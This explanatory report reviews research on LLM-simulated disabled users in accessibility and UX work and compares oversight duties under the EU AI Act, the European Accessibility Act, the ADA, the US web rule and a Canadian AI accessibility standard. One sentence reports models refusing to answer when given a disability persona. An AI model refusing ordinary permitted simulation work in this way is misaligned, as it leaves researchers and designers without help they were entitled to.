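In another test, Chen gave 14 models clear photos and a persona whose eyesight matched a given level of blur. At the strongest blur, where people could only guess, the models still named 84% to 98% of the objects. When Chen blurred the photos instead, every model became less accurate, and seven lost about as much accuracy as people did.

A designer who wants a rough idea of whether people with low vision can read a sign should give the model an altered picture of the sign rather than a description of their eyesight. The result may still be wrong for a particular person. An image filter based on each reader's vision gave roughly the right average in five of seven models, but it predicted individual results less accurately than the eye-chart rule did.

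Asking the model for an estimate also helps. When Chen asked what share of people with a given eyesight would recognise the objects, the three newest models predicted 80% to 98% of the real drop in accuracy. But the same method was badly wrong on some visual illusions, and nobody could have known which ones without human data.

### Stereotypes and refusals

Designers may also mistake clichés for insight when they use personas with intellectual disabilities. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) adds a stereotype detector to Persona-L, a tool that lets designers talk to simulated people with Down syndrome. Caregivers and specialists, including speech-language pathologists, judged the personas and the detector. The study found stereotypes in both the generated text and the design of Persona-L.

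Caregivers can recognise many clichés, but they can't be sure what someone with Down syndrome would think of an app. People with Down syndrome should review the personas too.

Models sometimes refuse to simulate a disabled user. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026) cites research in which models given a disability persona often refused to answer, although they rejected the underlying stereotypes when asked about them directly.

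### Evidence from the general population

Most comparisons of simulated and real users don't focus on disability. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) compared simulated clicks with those of 3,431 people in 12 studies, who had clicked where they would go first on a website, app or graph. The simulated clicks differed significantly from the real ones, partly because the models relied on associations between words, whereas people respond to the design.

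Lewis and Sauro reviewed 12 peer-reviewed papers in *A Review of Experiments with Synthetic Users*, only one of them about UX research. They counted 9 encouraging findings and 14 discouraging ones. Simulated answers sometimes matched human averages, but all three findings on how much people differ were discouraging. Many of the papers used models as old as GPT-3.5, so the exact error rates are out of date.

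*Lost in Simulation*, by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, found that an AI agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer.

Too little variation is likely to be an even bigger problem in disability research. Individual scores in the low-vision study ranged from 0% to 99%, so a simulated user who scores the average of 60% would misrepresent people at both ends.

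### The unlabelled button

Suppose a shop's website has a search box followed by a button with a magnifying glass icon. The developer forgot to label the button, so a screen reader just says "button". The team asks a model to play a blind customer and gets the reply, "I don't know what this button does, so I can't search."

A simulated user may find a real fault that an experienced screen reader user might get past in seconds. *More than Meets the Eye* (Borodin, Bigham and colleagues, 2010) describes how such users work out what a control does from the elements around it. For example, a button straight after a search box probably starts the search. They may also press the button, listen to the title of the next page, and remember the button's position for their next visit. In TPGi's *Accessibility testing as a screen reader user*, a tester uses the surrounding text and a name in the code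 to recognise a button that the screen reader doesn't announce as one.

The simulated customer's answer is invented, but there are good reasons to expect one like it. Much of what people write about unlabelled buttons is in guidelines, audits and complaints, which explain why they are barriers. Someone who gets past one in two seconds has little reason to write about it. The model's training data is therefore likely to contain more about the fault than about the workaround.

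A prompt such as "You are blind" adds to the bias because it mentions a disability but not, say, 15 years of practice with a screen reader, and the easiest way for a model to act out the disability is to fail at the task. A model that receives the whole page at once also never has to explore it by ear. *ScreenAudit* (2025) makes the related point that a model can guess how an interface will respond to people with different abilities but can't, by itself, try it with a screen reader or eye tracking.

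A prompt that mentions the 15 years might produce the workaround, since researchers have published it. The model could then make the opposite mistake of assuming that every user can work around every unlabelled button. Guessing is risky when two unlabelled buttons sit side by side and one deletes the order. The shop should label the search button in any case, because beginners may not know the workaround and the repair is easy.

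Better evidence would come from watching screen reader users with different amounts of experience try several unlabelled buttons, then having simulated users attempt the same tasks through a real screen reader, receiving the same words in the same order. *ScreenAudit* already operates mobile apps through a screen reader and passes the output to a model. Limiting simulated users to a keyboard isn't enough, because the keyboard-only agent tested by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues could still see the whole screen.

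The simulation would also have to be more accurate than a simple guess. If 14 of 20 people got past a button, predicting success for everyone would be right 70% of the time. A useful simulation would score above 70% and identify which people had trouble with which buttons. The test should use new sites, so that the model's training data can't include information about them.

NR's *Validation of Persona Simulation* describes a Norwegian project that examines which disabilities people can usefully simulate and how reliable the results are compared with tests by real users.

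### How well AI inspects an interface

In a heuristic evaluation, an expert checks an interface against broad usability rules, such as letting people undo their mistakes. *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (2025) reports that 24.3% of the problems GPT-4o identified were false alarms, some of them guesses about faults the system didn't have.

Human experts found more problems than GPT-4o under the rules on user control, including the freedom to cancel or undo, and on flexibility and efficiency, such as shortcuts. Both rules matter a great deal to someone who types with their eyes or moves through a page by keyboard, so a team shouldn't leave those checks to the model.

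AI can do better at finding accessibility faults that are clearly defined. The agents that audited scholarly websites found most of the failures experts had recorded, but also raised many possible false alarms.

Human inspectors miss a lot too. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025) cites early research in which one evaluator found 20% to 50% of the problems and five together found 55% to 90%. If evaluators found problems independently, the combined share would be:

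share found = 1 − (1 − share each evaluator finds)⁵

That gives 67% for evaluators who each find 20% of the problems, and 97% for those who each find 50%. The real results were lower, probably because evaluators tend to notice the same obvious problems.

Running one model five times may add little. In *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, Platt and Luchs (2025) had GPT-4o inspect 30 websites three times each. The model was fairly consistent about whether a problem existed but less consistent about how serious the problem was. Consistent answers can still be wrong, so a person has to confirm each problem and decide which to fix first, ideally after watching disabled users attempt the task.

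### What AI loses from real interviews

AI can also analyse interviews with real participants. In thematic analysis, researchers label passages of a transcript with short codes and group the codes into themes. *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human researchers, who found three themes that the model missed. GPT-4o's themes were more general and less closely tied to particular emotional experiences than the human ones. The model was also poor at choosing excerpts to support its codes.

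Another comparison, *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), found that the AI produced fewer, larger themes than a human analyst. Neither study was specifically about disabled people, but large themes can easily hide a problem that only one disabled participant has.

For example, a blind customer might tell the bank, "I don't check my balance on the bus, because my phone reads it out." If the model categorizes this as "difficulty checking balances", the bank may make the balance easier to find, which won't help her because her problem is privacy.

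*Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) cites earlier research that found about 80% agreement between human and AI themes, but warns that AI analysis can oversimplify the experiences of vulnerable people. If researchers find ten themes and the model finds eight of them, the two it misses could be the ones that matter most to disabled participants.

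*LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025) describes a safer process. The researchers read the interviews before using the model. They then reviewed every code, discarded those that oversimplified what people had said, and checked whether each theme reflected a shared meaning or just similar words. When a participant's speech is hard for speech recognition software to transcribe, someone should also check the transcript against the recording before the analysis begins, because it may contain words the participant never said.

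### Rehearsing with simulated participants

The case for simulation is strongest before a study begins. Disabled participants can be hard to recruit, and a broken prototype or a confusing question wastes their time. Participants in the survey by Natalie and colleagues took an average of 70 minutes and received $20, or about $17 an hour. If a simulated user finds a broken link first, participants don't have to use part of that time to report it.

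UX researchers who tried *UXAgent* (2025), which sends simulated users through a website, said the data were "not like real humans" but still "very helpful" for improving their study designs. In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026), 12 social scientists also saw value in trying out a study on simulated participants, but emphasised that simulated results can't replace human evidence.

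However, rehearsing interviews with simulated participants can distort the real study. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), one researcher worried that she would go into real interviews "carrying some preset themes". Another dismissed a surprising theme because it came from an AI. A team that remembers the expected answers and ignores the surprising ones may be less ready to hear something new from a disabled participant.

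### Paid participation and influence

Simulating users costs least in early research, but that is also when participants have the most influence. A blind customer who joins the bank's project at the start might persuade it to drop a photo-based identity check, but if she first sees the app a week before launch, she may only be able to get a button renamed. The bank should therefore use simulated users to help test the interview questions and the prototype, but not to decide what to build.

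Participants can also lose income. Suppose the bank planned four rounds of testing with eight disabled people at $100 each, and simulation replaced the first two. The testers would lose $1,600 in total. The bank could avoid this by spending the money on longer sessions or on a disabled consultant who helps plan the research.

Checking simulated answers is also work for disabled people. *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024) warns that it takes time and emotional effort, and that reading a false or trivial version of one's own life can be distressing. A company that wants disabled people to validate its personas should pay them. The paper also advises caution about simulating a minority group unless there is strong evidence that the training data came from its members, and not just from people writing about them.

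The most serious risk is false confidence, because simulated participants make it easier to leave disabled people out of a study while the final report still appears to include them. Disabled people already have a limited role in this research. According to *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility*, many studies of AI accessibility tools rely on the researchers themselves, students or developers, often as stand-ins for users.

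Similar criticism applies to older exercises in which designers wear a blindfold for an hour. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) cites research showing that people can mistake such exercises for lived experience and may come to see disabled people as less capable. The paper's tool lets designers change assumptions about how someone might use an interface and see the effects, but it doesn't speak as a neurodivergent person.

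AFB's *Recommendations* say that AI may complement human accessibility experts and usability testers but should not replace them. The evidence so far supports that position. For example, a bank can investigate straight away if a simulated customer can't find the "Pay" button, but even if 50 simulated customers find it easily, the bank still needs to watch disabled customers try to pay a bill.

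## What human oversight do laws and standards require?

Most accessibility laws require an organisation to provide something disabled people can use, but don't require a person to check the AI behind it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only of high-risk systems, which exclude most of the tools blind and deaf people use themselves. A Canadian standard specifies much more oversight, but it is voluntary.

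### Three duties in one lecture

Suppose a public university in the United States posts a recorded chemistry lecture with automatic captions. The lecturer says "Never add water to the acid", but the caption reads "Now add water to the acid". Three kinds of duty could help a deaf student.

| Duty | What the university would have to do |
|---|---|
| Provide an accessible result | Give her captions that convey what the lecturer said |
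| Have a person oversee the AI | Put someone in charge of checking and correcting the captions |
| Offer a person on request | Arrange a human captioner if she asks for one |

The US Justice Department's web rule for state and local government adopts WCAG 2.1 at Level AA, which requires captions on both recorded and live video. The rule covers public universities, including the content of their learning management systems, according to Campus Technology's *DOJ Extends Deadline for ADA Title II Compliance* (2026). WCAG sets no accuracy rate for captions and doesn't specify whether a person or software must write them.

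The wrong caption probably breaches the rule, because it doesn't convey what the lecturer said. But a university would comply if its automatic captions all happened to be right, even if nobody had checked them. In practice, someone has to check them, because the university can't otherwise know whether it complies. When money is short, though, a manager can cut the checking without immediately breaking the rule.

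### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 applies to high-risk systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, then assigns people to do so. They must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
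- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- halt the system safely, for example with a stop button.

These abilities need only be "appropriate and proportionate", so the article leaves a lot to judgement. The point about automation bias is especially weak, because a provider might satisfy it with an on-screen warning that doesn't help anyone catch errors.

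*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a 2025 position paper, describes possible compliance tests ranging from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the warning exists. In an experiment, a regulator could give overseers some outputs it knows are wrong and count how many they reverse, much as a publisher can plant errors in drafts.

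The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 16 also requires providers to make high-risk systems comply with the EU's two accessibility directives, one for public sector websites and apps and one for consumer products and services, according to the text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Providers should build accessibility in by design, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. *EU AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, also treats inaccessibility as a potential safety risk. For example, an overseer who works by keyboard can't halt a system whose stop button only responds to a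 mouse.

These duties don't apply yet. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) puts the delays at 16 and 12 months.

### Is an image description app high-risk?

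Under the Act, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first, described in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, applies if the system is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. This could include some assistive technology sold as a medical device. The second applies if the system has a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and biometrics.

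The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat that list as exhaustive. Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, so a company can't take its product off the list just by adding a human reviewer. The Commission's companion draft, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

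Describing pictures isn't on the list, so an image description app is normally not high-risk, even if people use it to read medicine labels. But an app that describes people may be, because the list includes emotion recognition, which means identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data such as a face or voice. The same may be true of captions that describe a speaker's tone. The table applies the draft's distinctions to both tools.

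| Output | Emotion recognition? |
|---|---|
| "She is smiling" | No, because anyone can see a smile |
| "He looks exhausted" | No, because fatigue is a physical state |
| "He looks angry" | Yes, if the app is meant to infer emotions from faces |
| "[raised voice]" in a caption | No, because anyone can hear it |
| "[angrily]" in a caption | Yes, if the tool is meant to infer emotions from voices |

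A blind person in a meeting may want to know that her manager looks angry. Helping the user doesn't seem to exempt a tool from the rules on emotion recognition, since the European Commission applies the term even to a smartwatch that reports the wearer's mood only to the wearer. None of the Commission's examples is a tool for blind or deaf people, so it is unclear how it would treat a general description app that sometimes mentions a mood. A developer could reduce the risk by having the app describe only what is visible, such as "He is frowning with his arms folded", which would also let the user draw her own conclusion.

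Descriptions of someone's background need similar care. The draft treats inferring ethnic origin or health from biometric data as high-risk, but not inferring age or gender. The Act bans some other inferences about individuals, including those about race and religion. An app can still mention a headscarf or a cross, because the draft doesn't count clothes and accessories as biometric data.

### Captions and exam proctoring

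An ordinary captioning tool isn't on the list either, but it can become part of a high-risk system. Suppose a university captions oral exams and feeds the text to an AI system that proposes grades. Grading is on the list, and the Commission's draft treats connected AI systems as one if their joint output influences a decision about an individual. If the captioning tool mistranscribed a student with dysarthria, the error could lower her mark, so the overseer would need access to the recording as well as the transcript.

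Exam proctoring software, which watches students for signs of cheating, is clearly high-risk. The European Commission's page of examples, *Education and vocational training*, includes a system that combines facial recognition, keystroke analysis and screen monitoring.

On the same page, the Commission also considers AI exempt when a human proctor notices a student who keeps looking away from the screen and uses the AI to confirm or dismiss the suspicion. Its reason is that the AI only improves on work a person has already done. But a blind student has no reason to look at the screen, and her screen reader commands may resemble the "unusual keystroke patterns" that the tool reports as suspicious. The people who most need protection from a false alert could then lose Article 14's safeguards.

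The exemption may not survive a legal challenge. The Commission says systems that profile people cannot use it, and analysing how a student types and moves to judge whether she cheated looks a lot like profiling.

The Act's list mostly covers AI that affects decisions about people and omits most AI that informs them. Proctoring software is subject to Article 14, but an app that a blind person uses to read a dose is not, even though a misread dose can do more harm than a false cheating alert. One argument for this distinction is that a student can't refuse to be judged by her university, whereas a blind person chooses her app and can delete it. Heavy duties might also lead developers to withdraw useful free apps from Europe. But the freedom to choose or delete an app offers little protection to someone who can't tell when it is wrong.

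### What the European Accessibility Act adds

The European Accessibility Act, *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), covers many services that fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. It sets accessibility requirements for listed products and services, including smartphones, ticket machines, consumer banking, e-books and online shops. Businesses have had to meet these requirements since June 2025, though some transition periods apply and very small service companies are exempt.

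The directive doesn't require a person to oversee AI. A publisher's e-books must be accessible whether an editor or a model wrote the alt text. Streaming apps must pass on subtitles in full and in sync with the picture, but this requirement covers how the app displays them, not whether anyone has checked the words. If a service falls short, consumers can complain to a national authority or go to court.

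### Effective communication in the United States

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires public bodies, and businesses open to the public, to communicate as effectively with disabled people as with others, and to provide aids and services where necessary. Examples in the Justice Department's regulations include qualified interpreters, qualified readers and real-time captioning. A public body must give "primary consideration" to the aid the disabled person asks for. It may offer a different one that works as well, or refuse one that would impose an undue burden or fundamentally alter its service.

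This duty comes close to offering a person on request. If the deaf student wants a human captioner for a live seminar, the university has to take her request seriously. But the ADA guarantees only effective communication, so software could be enough when one lecturer speaks clearly into a microphone, though it might not be when twelve people talk over each other. The regulations list captioning without distinguishing human from automatic captions, so whether software is enough depends on how well its captions work.

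To win that argument, the student may need evidence of errors she can't hear. The university should compare a sample of the captions with the recording before it refuses a captioner.

### The US web rule and automated repair

The Justice Department adopted its web rule in April 2024. The department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gave public bodies another year to comply.

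| Public body | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Population of 50,000 or more | 24 April 2026 | 26 April 2027 |
| Smaller population, or a special district government | 26 April 2027 | 26 April 2028 |

A state university normally uses its state's population, so its date is 26 April 2027.

One reason for the delay was that technology had not taken over as much of the work as the Department of Justice had expected. The department concluded that generative AI "does not yet reliably automate the remediation of inaccessible content at scale", so public bodies still have to do much of this work by hand. A member of Congress had also written that AI couldn't reliably repair science and mathematics materials at scale, and that making them accessible required human oversight.

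The Department relied on letters like this and its own observations, which are fairly weak evidence of what the tools can do. But its conclusion fits the 2026 repair experiments, in which language models left many faults in place and added new ones. The Department used the conclusion only as a reason for moving the dates. A public body may still repair its pages entirely with AI if the result meets WCAG, and it remains responsible if the result doesn't.

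Accessibility organisations opposed any delay, arguing that even complex learning technology can be accessible if designers plan for it from the start, and that waiting would deny disabled students equal participation. The Department acknowledged that some disabled people would have to request accessible documents and wait for them. Reed Smith's *DOJ extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Title II of the ADA* (2026) explains that the interim rule changes only the dates, but that the Department has signalled it will review the requirements further.

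### What the Canadian standard asks for

Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2), published in December 2025, requires organisations that adopt it to make AI systems and their outputs accessible. They must also plan where humans will have control and keep a traceable chain of human responsibility for the systems' decisions.

When AI makes or assists a decision about someone, that person can choose a process without AI, or one in which a human directly oversees and verifies the decision. Either option must be as complete and timely as the automated one. The people making these decisions must understand the needs of disabled people in that field. An organisation that replaces human decisions with AI must keep staff with this expertise, which makes it harder to get rid of everyone who could provide the alternative.

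In one of the standard's examples, a deaf person must be free to decline AI sign language interpretation and get a human interpreter without penalty. In another, a blind student must be able to refuse AI proctoring that may track eye movements and have a human proctor instead.

The standard justifies these options with an idea it calls statistical discrimination. A system can be unfair to people who are far from average even when its training data includes them in the right proportion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that proctoring software wrongly flags 2% of honest sighted students and 60% of honest blind ones. In an exam with 1,998 sighted students and two blind ones, all honest, the average rate of false alerts is:

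(1,998 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.60) ÷ 2,000 = 2.06%

The average barely changes, even though each blind student is more likely than not to be accused. The standard therefore also requires organisations to report performance separately for disabled people.

Disabled people must have a role throughout, including in design, procurement and monitoring. Organisations must pay them fairly for testing a system before it goes into use. The tools for monitoring AI must also be accessible, so that disabled employees can oversee it themselves. The technical committee that wrote the standard was subject to a rule that at least 30% of the experts on such committees must be disabled people with lived experience.

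The standard is less clear about everyday assistive tools. The choice between human and AI decisions doesn't obviously apply to an image description, because the description isn't a decision about the user. An employer that wants to replace a blind employee's human reader with an app must assess possible inequities together with her, and its plan for using AI must explain how users can opt for a human alternative. But someone who downloads an app for herself may have no organisation to ask for that alternative.

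Canada's accessibility standard for AI is voluntary by default. Accessibility Standards Canada can't enforce its standards, and Baker Botts' *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence* adds that no other authority in Canada can legally enforce this one. A law or contract could still make the standard binding. For example, a hospital could require compliance from a company that sells it a signing avatar.

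### What a user can do after an error

The table compares the five texts. The "Who must check" column includes anyone with a duty to make sure that the result is right.

| Text | Who must check | What | When | What the user can do after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | People the deployer assigns | High-risk systems and their output | During use, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Complain to a regulator and, for some decisions, ask for an explanation |
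| European Accessibility Act | The business, by any method | Listed products and services | Since June 2025 | Complain to a national authority or go to court |
| ADA, effective communication | The public body or business, by any method | Whether communication works for the person | Whenever she needs it | Ask for a different aid, complain or sue |
| US web rule | The public body, by any method | Web content and apps, against WCAG 2.1 AA | From April 2027 or April 2028 | Ask for an accessible version or sue |
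| CAN-ASC-6.2 | People with relevant expertise, on request | Decisions that AI makes or assists | Before and during use | Contest the decision, appeal, or have the harm recorded in a public registry |

The Canadian standard offers the most detailed remedies. An organisation must publish a timeline for handling complaints, let people contest decisions anonymously, and stop using a system that no longer meets the accessibility criteria until it has fixed the problem. But the standard is voluntary, so a disabled person can't sue an organisation just for ignoring it. The ADA's wording on AI is much less detailed, but a disabled person can sue under it, and a court can order changes and make the public body pay their legal fees.

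Enforcement so far has concerned results and claims rather than oversight. In 2022, the University of California, Berkeley, agreed in a consent decree with the Justice Department to make its free online courses and videos accessible. The FTC penalized accessiBe for allegedly misleading advertising. The FCC's rules for captioned calls don't guarantee callers a human captioner. Article 14 doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can enforce it yet.

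### When the overseer can't perceive the output

Rules like Article 14 work best when the overseer can compare the AI's output with something else. An admissions officer can open an application that a system has rejected, but a blind person who hears an app's description of a picture can't look at the picture to check it. Being able to override or stop the app doesn't help her decide when to do so.

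Putting description apps in the high-risk category wouldn't solve this on its own. The AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so when a blind woman uses an app to read her post at home, no organisation has to assign anyone to oversee it. She would depend on the measures the app's provider had built in. These could include a button that connects her to a sighted interpreter, but Article 14 doesn't specifically require such a handover.

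Accessible controls alone don't always let a disabled person check an AI system's output. If a university assigns a blind employee to oversee its proctoring software, Article 16 should ensure that she can operate the dashboard with her screen reader and hear that a student looked away 14 times. But she can't watch the video to see whether the student was reading hidden notes, so she needs a sighted colleague to describe it.

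That is no reason to keep a blind employee out of the job. A sighted proctor can see where the student is looking but misunderstand why, and the blind employee may be the first to realise that the student is using a screen reader.
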